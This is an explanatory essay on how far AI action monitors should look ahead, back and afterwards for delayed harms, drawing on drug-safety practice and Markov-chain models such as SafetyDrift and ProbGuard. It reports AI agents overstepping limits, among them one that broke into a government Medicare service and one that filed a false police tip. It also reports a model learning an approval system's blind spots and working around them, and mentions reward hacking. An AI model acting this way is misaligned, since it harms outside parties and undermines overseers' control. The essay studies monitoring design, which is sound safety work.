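# How far ahead AI action monitors should look for delayed harms

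## What action monitors judge and how time enters

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as editing files, running commands on a server, sending email or issuing a prescription. An action monitor is a program that scores an agent's proposed or completed actions for risk and can pass, hold or block them. Papers often call it a guardrail. Most monitors now in use score one action at a time, just before it runs, which suits harms that follow immediately. Other harms appear weeks later, or build up from many small actions that each look acceptable. Whoever sets up a monitor has to choose how much of the past it covers, how far ahead it predicts, and how long people keep watching after the action runs.

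### What a monitor receives and returns

After a person gives an agent a task, the agent works in a loop. It picks an action, a tool carries the action out, and the agent reads the result before picking the next one. The sequence of actions and results in one run is a trajectory. The monitor sits between the agent and its tools, so it receives each proposed action before the mail server or the file system does.

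Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write such a monitor as a function:

yₜ = f(aₜ, Hₜ, u, T)

Here aₜ is the action the agent proposes at step t, Hₜ is the history (every earlier action with its result), u is the user's request and T is the description of the available tools. The output yₜ is a label of safe, controversial or unsafe. The result of aₜ is not an input, because it does not exist yet.

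The monitor then turns its label into a response. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) chooses whether to execute the call, ask a human or refuse, which correspond to pass, hold and block. It asks a human when an action may be reasonable but lacks a safety-critical detail, rests on unclear authority or has a large, irreversible effect. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) adds a warning, which lets the action run. Designs also differ in what happens after a block. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), a block ends the run, and an error or timeout in the checker counts as a block. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) sends back a short explanation, and the agent may revise its proposal up to twice.

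Monitors also differ in how much of the history they receive. The guard in *OSGuard* gets the instruction, the current state of the screen and the candidate action, but no earlier steps. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* gets the original request and up to 20 earlier steps. The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gets the user's messages and the coding agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Anthropic leaves out the prose because it might lead the classifier to approve something it should stop, and the tool results because they can contain instructions that an attacker has planted. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

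### Scoring the next step

Near-term scoring means that the score covers only the harm an action does at once, or the harm that the very next step brings. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, give an unusually explicit version. Their monitor estimates

Pr(yₜ₊₁ = 1 | zₜ, cₜ),

the probability that the following action is a risky one. The term zₜ stands for signals from inside the model while it reasons: a score for internal activity typical of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word. The term cₜ stands for circumstances, such as the step number and the type of the previous action. To get the labels, the researchers look at what happens one step later and record a 1 if it is bad.

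They tested this in a text-based household game to which they had added shortcuts, such as an action that selects an easy grader. When they flagged the riskiest 20% of steps, they caught 31% of bad next actions using all the features and 20% using the reward-hacking score alone. Open exploits, a narrower category, were easier to catch, and the score alone caught 68% of them. Under this labelling, an action that looks fine at step 5 but causes a loss at step 45 is labelled 0, so a monitor fitted to these labels cannot learn about the loss.

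"Most production guardrails operate per-call," Yang writes, and this is true of the large coding products. Anthropic's classifier evaluates actions one by one, and this mode is now the default in Claude Code, according to Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*. OpenAI's equivalent for its Codex agent reviews fewer actions, because it judges only those that would leave the sandbox, the enclosed area in which the agent may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewer judges the other 720 and denies 7. These monitors score one action at a time, but some read a good deal of history to do so.

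It makes sense to start with immediate hazards because they are easier to define and quicker to label than delayed harms. *StepGuard* (2026) gives two sentences of instructions for labelling a single action, which is unsafe if, for example, it exceeds the authorised scope or relies on compromised information. To label a whole trajectory, it requires an account of the evidence, the intent and the consequences, and then a decision about which step was the first or main unsafe one. If a harm takes three months to appear, its label also takes at least three months to collect. By contrast, Mou and colleagues assembled more than 7,000 steps labelled for immediate hazards for testing alone, and a guard trained on similar data, with its feedback passed to the agent, cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average.

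Some actions also can't be undone. *Mind the GAP* (2026) points out that a query sends its contents to the data source as soon as it runs, whatever the model does with the answer. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deletions and outgoing messages as irreversible, and treats irreversibility as one of the main reasons to monitor in real time. For these actions, a check before execution is more useful than any later review. Such a check need not block many legitimate actions. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls. Even short-range monitoring is only partly solved, however. The same classifier let through 17% of the actions in which an agent had really overstepped what its user wanted, though that sample had only 52 cases.

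### A leak in three harmless steps

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) opens with an agent that reads a private certificate, as its task allows, and copies one field into a note. Nothing has left the organisation yet. Later the agent emails the note to someone outside, which leaks the private field. Such emails are routine, so a monitor that receives only the email has no sign that anything is wrong, and a monitor that received the first two steps separately had no reason to stop either. *Mind the GAP* gives a medical case in which a model makes two permitted queries, one to a patient list and one to a medication database, and then combines the results into information it should not have.

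Tightening the threshold reduces leaks but can also stop many harmless emails. Suppose that a fraction p of such emails leak something and that the monitor can't distinguish them from harmless ones. It must then let both kinds through at the same rate, q, so leaks occur in a fraction p × q of runs. Keeping that fraction to α or less requires q to be at most α/p, so the monitor must stop at least 1 − α/p of the harmless emails. If one email in four leaks and the operator tolerates a leak in one run out of ten, the monitor must stop at least 60% of the harmless emails. A monitor that also sees the earlier read can distinguish the two kinds.

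The choice of statistic can also hide the problem. A 50-action run with one leak has a harmful-step rate of 2%, even if every third run leaks. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to divert an agent from its task. They tuned one gate to keep the harmful-step rate low. At three of the four settings they show, the share of runs with harm was the same as with no gate (13.3% in two cases and 22.5% in the third). Operators who report harm per action should therefore also report harm per run.

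OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it grows and can pause the session.

### Lookahead, lookback and follow-up

The question of how far ahead a monitor should look combines three separate settings. Suppose an agent that tidies a company's storage cuts the time backups are kept from a year to 30 days. Nothing breaks at first, but ten weeks later an accountant needs an old file and the only copy is gone.

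Lookahead is how far ahead a monitor predicts an action's consequences before letting it run, measured in steps or time. With a lookahead of one step, the monitor predicts only that the new setting will save without an error, so the action passes. With a lookahead of 90 days, it might flag the missing backup.

Lookback is how much past activity the monitor considers when judging what an action adds to or completes. If the agent had switched off the company's second set of backups the day before, a one-week lookback would include that, but a one-session lookback might miss it.

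Follow-up is how long someone watches outcomes after the action has run, to find out what it led to. For the backups, this could be a monthly test restore. Whoever sets up the monitor has to arrange follow-up separately, because no score computed before the action can include it.

A longer lookback does not make up for a short follow-up. In March 2026 the trade news site IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI was reviewing its internal coding agents' interactions within 30 minutes of completion. Such a review can cover everything the agent did, but its record ends soon after the run, so it cannot include the loss of the accountant's file in week ten. Yu and colleagues' harm ledger has the same limit because they compute it only from the executed steps.

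A longer lookahead does not replace lookback either. A monitor can predict only from what it has received. If that is just an email with a note attached, predicting a year ahead instead of a day will not reveal where the note's contents came from. Predictions can also be wrong, and only follow-up shows how often. Follow-up comes too late to help the first people harmed, but it protects later runs.

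Some products look back at a monitor's earlier denials. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that Codex interrupts a turn after 3 consecutive denials, or after 10 denials within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code stops and turns to a person after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in a session. These counters catch an agent that keeps trying actions the monitor denies, but a long series of small acts that the monitor approves doesn't add to the count.

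### What drug safety offers, and where the comparison is weak

Medicine has dealt with late and cumulative harms for much longer. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) overview *Pharmacovigilance* defines pharmacovigilance as the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of adverse effects and other problems with medicines. It is needed because trials before approval are small and short. Under *Population Exposure* (1995), an EMA guideline for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions, about 1,500 people take a new drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. Regulators do not expect these trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Most adverse events first occur within a few months, but some serious ones may start only after six months, when few patients remain under observation. Even if none of the 100 patients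 treated for a year has a serious event, the true rate could still be 3%, because at that rate about one in twenty groups of 100 patients would have no such events.

Monitoring therefore continues after approval. Patients and health professionals report suspected reactions, and in the EU these reports go into a shared database, EudraVigilance. A committee of medicines-safety experts evaluates signals and can recommend regulatory action. A signal is evidence of a possible new link between a drug and a harm that is strong enough to investigate. Regulators also use later studies, the medical literature and data from everyday care because, as EMA notes, some side effects may appear only after tens or hundreds of thousands of people have used a medicine. Discovery can still be slow. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* (Alvaro, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 39 years to realise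 that aspirin could cause gastric bleeding, and 20 more for this to become public knowledge.

A monitored agent in daily use is in some ways like a drug after approval. But no published work seems to derive a monitor's lookahead, lookback or follow-up from drug-safety methods, so each application of those methods to monitors is an inference that needs its own justification.

Aspirin was the same molecule throughout those 39 years, while AI agents change within months. After the failures in its long-running model, OpenAI trained the model further, rebuilt the safeguards and restored access before late July 2026. Staff observations from before the pause therefore described a system that was no longer in use. A six-month follow-up can easily outlast the version under study, leaving reports of harm divided among versions.

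A drug also comes with a dose and a list of conditions it treats, while the same agent can be used in very different ways. Vorwerck describes one coding agent at three companies. The first had it run experiments for self-driving software from ten at night until five in the morning. At the second, one engineer used it in twenty-minute bursts for log audits and similar jobs. The third gave it to all 550 employees and connected it to sales, support and data systems. The rate of harm at one company is a poor guide to the rate at the others, and it is unclear what would count as one dose. Agents are easier to study than drugs in one respect, because an operator can rerun an old situation with new safeguards, as OpenAI did, although the agent does not always take the same actions.

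The most awkward difference is that an agent can react to the monitor, while a drug cannot react to the reporting system. OpenAI found that its long-running model could learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them. Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, and they stop a run after repeated denials partly to make such attempts less likely. When a monitor's alarms become rarer, the agent may be behaving better or it may have found actions that the monitor passes. An operator can't tell which from the alarm count, but can from records of actual outcomes collected independently of the monitor.

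## Describing when each kind of harm appears

Before choosing a lookahead, a lookback or a follow-up, an operator needs a list of the harms that the agent could plausibly cause, with a short description of how each one unfolds in time. Four entries per harm are enough to start with:

- its latency, which is the time from the action to the harm
- whether one act causes it, or many acts together
- whether anyone can undo it, and until when
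- how someone would notice it, and how long that would take.

The last entry includes the detection lag, the time from the harm's occurrence to its discovery. It is easy to confuse with latency, because often people know only the total:

time from action to discovery = latency + detection lag

When a harm is discovered 90 days after the action that caused it, it may have taken 90 days to occur, or it may have occurred at once and gone unnoticed. If the harm was slow to occur, the operator may have had weeks to reverse the action, and a monitor that predicted far enough ahead might have stopped it. If the harm occurred at once, predicting beyond the next step adds nothing, and the operator would do better to read the logs sooner.

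### Four patterns in time

An immediate harm follows its action within seconds or minutes. *Drug-induced cardiac arrest* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who received sugammadex, a drug that reverses muscle relaxants, after a heart procedure. Within two minutes his heart trace had changed, and then his heart stopped. An AI agent might cause immediate harm by emailing a client's file to the wrong person.

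A single act can also have a late effect. In the earlier example, an agent shortens how long a company keeps its backups. Suppose the storage service deletes the older copies 14 days after the change, and the accountant asks for one of them on day 70. If the harm is the accountant's missing file, its latency is 70 days and its detection lag is zero. If the harm is the deletion, its latency is 14 days and its detection lag is 56 days. Dating the harm from the deletion is more useful, because nobody can recover the copies after that.

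How someone would notice the harm also matters. A test restore in the first two weeks would succeed because the old copies still exist. A later test would fail, but by then it would be too late to recover them. To catch the problem within the two weeks, the operator has to compare the retention setting with what it should be. Checking the state that an action leaves behind can reveal a late harm while it is still reversible, whereas watching outcomes can reveal it only after it has happened.

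In the backup case the agent does nothing further, but other delayed harms result from the agent's own later steps. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a minor error early in a trajectory can cascade into high-impact actions. If an agent misreads a currency at step 4 and places a large order at step 60, the latency is 56 steps, and the monitor scores 56 more actions, including the order, before the damage is done. Steps are a better unit than days for this kind of harm because the same 56 steps might take ten minutes, or a week if the agent has to wait for replies.

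Some harms build up from many acts, none of which would cause the harm alone. Suppose an agent handles a company's access requests. Over six months it grants one contractor's account a series of small permissions, until the account can both register a supplier and pay it, which makes fraud easy. Long-term use of painkillers such as ibuprofen can damage the bowel similarly. *Cross-national pharmacovigilance of drug-induced intestinal obstruction* (Liu and Wu, 2026) explains that the drugs cause ulcers, and that scarring where the ulcers were narrows the bowel and can block it.

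When a harm builds up over several actions, the operator has to specify which action latency is measured from. If a patient has taken a drug daily for eight months and falls ill today, the latency is about 240 days from the first dose and less than one day from the last. Latency from the first action shows how far back a monitor needs to look to include everything that contributed, while latency from the last shows how long to keep watching after the agent stops.

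It isn't always clear whether a harm builds up. Ren and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrest and benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. People who took up to one standard daily dose had 2.64 times the risk of non-users, and people who took more had 2.90 times the risk. Most of the increase was therefore already present at the lower dose, although the risk also rose with the length of use. An operator with evidence like this should enter "possibly both" and keep the harm on the list for the longer lookback.

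Finally, a harm can happen immediately but be discovered late. A check before the action could prevent it, as with any immediate harm. But if the check fails, the harm can continue or recur for months because nobody affected is in a position to notice it.

### How much latency varies among drugs

There is little data on how long harms from agents take to appear, but drug reports give some idea of how widely such delays can vary. Ren and colleagues analysed 66,431 reports of cardiac arrest submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected drug reactions between 2004 and mid-2024. Among the reports with usable dates, 37.5% of the events occurred within seven days. Another 22.4% occurred after more than a year, so monitoring each patient for a year would have missed them.

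The share of late events could be too high or too low. Cardiac arrest has many causes, and the longer people take a drug, the more likely they are to have an unrelated arrest during treatment. But doctors are probably less inclined to suspect a drug after two uneventful years, so they may not report some late cases.

Liu and Wu used the same database to study intestinal obstruction and the 50 drugs that appeared most often in the reports. They could calculate the latency from the start of treatment for only 43.6% of report-drug pairs, mainly because dates were missing. The median latency was 100 days. The middle half ranged from 19 to 469 days, and the middle 80% from 3 to 1,459 days (about four years).

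Median latency can differ widely between drugs in the same class. Liu and Wu estimated a median of 222 days for the broad class of cancer and immune drugs, but the median was 24 days for doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, and 248 days for infliximab, which dampens the immune system. Applying the class median to doxorubicin would place the typical case about nine times too late. Across all the drugs, class accounted for only about 2% of the variation in latency. By analogy, an operator should be wary of assigning one latency to every "file operation" or every "database change", and should ask how each particular harm comes about.

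Even for a single drug, the median time to harm can be misleading. With infliximab, the median was 248 days and 76% of the obstructions came after more than 30 days, but nearly 18% came within the first week, almost as large a share as with doxorubicin. Few came in between. Some of the early cases may have nothing to do with the drug, because infliximab treats Crohn's disease, which can itself block the bowel. Whatever their cause, the median doesn't reflect these early cases, so it is better to record an early, a middle and a late figure for each harm.

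The late figure also depends on how far back the records go. Liu and Wu excluded intervals of more than ten years as implausible, so their results could not include longer latencies. An operator who deletes an agent's logs after 90 days imposes a much shorter limit. If a harm appears in month five, nobody can trace it to the action that caused it, so the operator's data will seem to show that all harms appear quickly.

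### Two harms that came to light months later

Two incidents from 2026 had almost no latency but long detection lags. The better documented one concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the incident to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

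OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that. The agency's staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces a company statement that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics and had written files to the server, but had not accessed individual patients' records. In an earlier email, on 10 September, OpenAI had said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. An operator may thus know that a harm has happened well before knowing how large it is, so the two dates deserve separate entries.

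The political consequences were larger than the direct ones. Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

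OpenAI found the breach only because another incident in July, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, had prompted it to review earlier training and evaluation runs. Without it, the lag might have been much longer. In March the company was already carrying out reviews within 30 minutes, but these covered its internal coding agents, and this agent was running in training and evaluation.

In the other incident, on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits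 a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and established that nobody had forwarded it to officers.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, though on these dates the delay was nearer twelve weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. For the tip, this was partly luck, because a detective might have spent days following it up. That would have been a separate harm from the false record, which existed as soon as the model submitted the form. The wasted police time would have had its own latency, and Anthropic could have prevented it by warning the police in time. A table of when harms appear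 should give the false record and the wasted police time separate rows.

The warning came 83 days after the action in the Medicare case and 81 days after it in the police tip case, but the two delays call for different remedies. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and 9 to report it, so searching its logs sooner would have saved most of the time. About a third of OpenAI's 83 days passed after it had documented the breach, and it then wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public. Anyone preparing for a similar harm should find out whom to contact at the organisations their agents may affect.

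Detection lags can be longer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a case from January 2026 that the company identified only in August. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch of runs with internet access, which staff found while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The lag in such cases depends heavily on which records people choose to search. Lags from known incidents also understate how long detection takes, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet.

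### Five harms written down

The table fills in the four entries for five harms. "Measured" means the figure comes from records of one or more real cases. The backup figures continue the invented example above. Clozapine is an antipsychotic that slows the bowel. Its figures come from the 436 pairings for which Liu and Wu had usable dates.

| Harm | Latency | One act or many | Can be undone until | How someone notices, and detection lag |
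|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email takes a client's file to the wrong person | Seconds (guess) | One | The agent sends it (guess) | The recipient replies; hours, or never (guess) |
| An agent shortens backup retention, and old copies disappear | 14 days (guess) | One | Day 14 (guess) | A restore fails; 8 weeks (guess) |
| An agent keeps renewing clozapine, and the patient's bowel becomes blocked | Median 100 days from the first dose, middle half 23 to 770 (measured) | Probably many (guess) | The blockage forms (guess) | The patient goes to hospital; days, but longer to suspect the drug (guess) |
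| An agent sends the police a false tip | None (measured) | One | Someone acts on the tip (guess) | The developer searches its logs; 72 days (measured, one case) |
| An agent breaks into a government data service | None (measured) | Several within one run | Never, for data already copied (guess) | The developer reviews old runs; up to 54 days (measured, one case) |

The deadlines for undoing an action are usually the easiest guesses to replace, because an operator can look them up in a system's settings or ask the provider. The operator can replace a guess about detection lag by planting a harmless fault, such as a wrong retention setting on a test server, and timing how long the staff take to find it. Guesses about latency are harder to replace. An operator could measure the backup figure within weeks by running a trial on a copy of the storage system, but the figure for a harm like the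 blocked bowel can only come from following real cases.

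## Calculating the chance of harm within a set number of steps

A monitor needs an estimate of how likely a harm is within the next 5 or 50 steps, given what the agent has done so far in the run. This is more specific than a list of latencies, which gives an operator a rough idea of how far away each harm might be. One way to estimate this probability is to record many runs, sort the situations into a few states, and count how often agents go from one state to another. SafetyDrift and ProbGuard, two monitors for AI agents, both use this method.

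### A state that the agent cannot leave

The counts define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state. If harm is an absorbing state, which the chain can enter but never leave, the chance of being in it after h steps equals the chance that the harm has happened within those steps.

In the simplest case there is one ordinary state, and at every step the agent has a probability p of leaving it for the harmful one. The chance of harm within h steps is then

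1 − (1 − p)ʰ

If p is 0.07, this gives 7% for one step, 30% for five, 77% for twenty and 97% for fifty. A monitor that predicts one step ahead and blocks any step with a chance of harm above 10% would allow every step, yet about three in four runs would lead to harm within 20 steps. Shields, programs that block risky actions by AI systems learning through trial and error, have a similar weakness. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee that the total chance of reaching a bad state stays below the chosen limit.

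With more states, the one-step probabilities go into a table, the transition matrix P, in which each row is a current state and each column a possible next state. Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and its h-th power gives those for h steps:

Pr(harm within h steps, starting from state i) = the entry of Pʰ in row i and the "harm" column

### SafetyDrift's five risk levels

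Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, applied this method to agents doing office and technical tasks. They describe an agent's situation in three parts:

- data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has read so far (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials)
- tool power, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far (reading, writing files, running code or using the network)
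- reversibility, which is full, partial or none.

Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent that has only read sensitive data is at the mild level. If it then uses the network, it moves to critical, or to violated if the action is irreversible. Data exposure and tool power never reset during a run, even if the agent moves on to unrelated work.

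An agent reaches the violated level only by combining sensitive data or credentials, network use and an irreversible action. This rule fits the certificate leak described earlier, but few other harms. An agent that shortened a company's backup retention without reading anything sensitive would never get beyond the mild level, however many files the company lost.

The researchers estimated these one-step probabilities from 2,375 transitions in 285 runs:

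| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A mild agent can reach a violation within two steps in three main ways. It can go there at once (0.13), stay mild and then go there (0.74 × 0.13), or become elevated first (0.13 × 0.07). These add up to 0.235, or 23.5%. Repeating the calculation for longer horizons gives:

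| Starting level | Within 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 27% | 78% | 98% |
| Mild | 13% | 45% | 84% | 98% |
| Elevated | 7% | 30% | 77% | 97% |
| Critical | 7% | 30% | 77% | 97% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori's own five-step figures are slightly different (46.3% for mild and 29.5% for critical), presumably because they used unrounded probabilities.

A safe agent scores zero with a lookahead of one step, although it has a 27% chance of a violation within five steps. With a lookahead of 50 steps, all four levels score 97% or 98%, so the score no longer helps to decide which agents to stop. A monitor using this matrix needs a lookahead between one and 50 steps, where the levels' scores still differ.

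Agents at the mild level score higher for risk than agents at the critical level, even though the higher levels were riskier within each kind of task. This is because the mild level came up disproportionately often in communication tasks, all of which led to violations, while agents reached the critical level in every kind of task. An operator who pools very different jobs in one matrix can therefore get a misleading ranking.

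### Why an unlimited horizon fails here

As h grows without limit, the chance of a violation approaches 100% from every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to their design, in which exposure and tool power can only grow and a critical agent always has some chance of a violation. They also note that real agents finish their tasks and stop, so what matters is the chance of a violation within the expected length of the task.

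Their runs lasted 2 to 25 steps, averaging 8.3, and 52% of them contained a violation. For an agent that starts at the safe level, the chain gives a 78% chance of a violation within 20 steps. The chain has no state for a finished task, so it keeps adding risk after most real runs would have ended.

In SafetyDrift's chain, the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state is always 100%, so an alarm based on the unlimited horizon would go off at the first step of every run. Comparing actions would not help either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that blocks an action if it is much more likely than the best available action to lead eventually to an unsafe state. The shield would block nothing in SafetyDrift's chain, because that chance is the same for every action.

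Adding a second absorbing state for finished tasks would make the chance of a violation over an unlimited horizon informative. Suppose that at each step a critical agent has a 7% chance of a violation and a 13% chance of finishing. The chance of a violation before it finishes is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.13), or 35%. An operator could estimate the finishing rate from the same recorded runs.

A limited horizon must be long enough to cover the gap between an action and the harm it causes. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a robot that predicts two moves ahead. It can avoid a nearby vat of acid, but it cannot tell that a conveyor belt leads to another vat.

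*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield with lookaheads ranging from 6 to 200 steps. In one simulated task, the agent chooses between two roads and stays on its chosen road for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk of an accident. With lookaheads of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of runs were unsafe, while no runs were unsafe with lookaheads of 100 steps or more.

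In a task where the agent collects rewards close to a dangerous gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also cut the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24. In an aircraft task whose runs ended after 20 steps, all lookaheads of 25 steps or more gave the same result. Predicting beyond the end of a run is not useful when harm can occur only during the run.

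### What SafetyDrift's detection rate measures

To test SafetyDrift, Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote 40 tasks, ten each in communication, data handling, system administration and code debugging. An agent built on Claude Sonnet did each task 5 to 10 times in a simulated environment, for a total of 357 runs. Fixed rules labelled about 85% of the steps, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. The monitor uses a separate transition matrix for each type of task and intervenes when the chance of a violation exceeds a threshold.

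On 72 runs held out for testing, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. On average, it warned 3.7 steps before the violation. Claude Haiku, judging each step in isolation, detected 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. When the researchers also gave it the three most recent actions, it detected 57.9% but wrongly flagged 47.1%.

The types of task differed enormously, however:

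| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Under 5% from any level |

A rule that ignores everything the agent does and flags all communication and data-handling runs performs about as well as SafetyDrift. Across the 357 runs, it catches 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flags 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The researchers chose the 72 test runs to keep the same mix of task types and outcomes. If the mix was exact, the rule catches 36 of the 38 violations in the test runs (94.7%) and wrongly flags 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), identical to SafetyDrift's figures.

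The five-step probabilities may explain this. A monitor that used them with any threshold between 5% and 56% would flag every data-handling run and no technical run, whatever the agent did. The researchers favour a threshold of around 40% to 50%, which falls within that range.

Nothing else in the paper rules out this explanation. None of the monitors used for comparison relies on the task type alone. The researchers tested removing parts of the state, but they kept the task types, and they measured how well the model predicted the next state, not how many violations it caught. They also built a version that keeps track of the previous risk level, and it scored the same 94.7% and 11.8%. They conclude that extra memory brings no practical benefit, but one would also expect identical scores if the task type decided the outcome. The lead time doesn't rule out this explanation either, because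 a rule that flags a run at its first step gives the longest possible lead time.

The detection rate is therefore no evidence that the monitor does more than identify the type of task. To show foresight, a monitor would have to distinguish the 80 data-handling runs with a violation from the 20 without, or find the 6 violations among the technical runs. A better test would also hold out whole tasks, because the researchers split the data by run, so repeats of one task could end up in both training and testing. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated their own monitor in *DreamGuard* on SafetyDrift's data, so the weakness affects later work too.

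The labels are another reason for doubt, because they depend on which tools the agent used. An email sent after reading sensitive data can count as a violation even if the agent had removed everything sensitive from it. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks, where the goal is often to send something. An operator can still use the differences between task types without a Markov chain, for example by requiring approval for outgoing messages in communication tasks and leaving debugging agents alone.

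### ProbGuard and the chance of staying safe

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds the states from predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment. For a household robot, these could be "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away for at least ten minutes". Three predicates give up to eight states, and an expert removes any that are impossible. A state is unsafe if the stove is on and the robot has been away for at least ten minutes. Including elapsed time in the state lets the chain represent a danger that grows while nothing else changes.

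ProbGuard learns the chain by counting transitions in recorded runs. A possible transition may be missing from a small sample, so the method adds one to the count of each transition that the expert considers possible:

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of all observed moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of possible next states. If a state has two possible next states and none of its 18 recorded moves led to the unsafe one, the estimated probability of moving there is 1/20, or 5%. With few recordings, much of the estimated risk can come from this adjustment. Wang and colleagues used unadjusted frequencies for self-driving cars because the adjusted version would have needed an impractical number of runs for its statistical guarantee.

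While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that it will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. In one illustration, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's instructions, which might lead the agent to turn off the stove before leaving. By default the calculation has no time limit, so it is useful only if the chain includes some way for a run to end or settle safely, which SafetyDrift's chain lacks.

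Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model, with 30 recorded runs for each scenario. It warned before the collision or traffic violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on separate safe runs, and its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead. In three scenarios, though, the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of these only 0.01 seconds ahead. Each check took about a tenth of a second, so the 0.01-second warning would have been too late in practice.

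ProbGuard gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, at a threshold of 0.7, where it also flagged every safe scenario. At a threshold of 0.5, its longest warning was 23.02 seconds and its false positive rate was 75%. A monitor that flags everything can warn very early, so warning times are comparable only at similar false positive rates.

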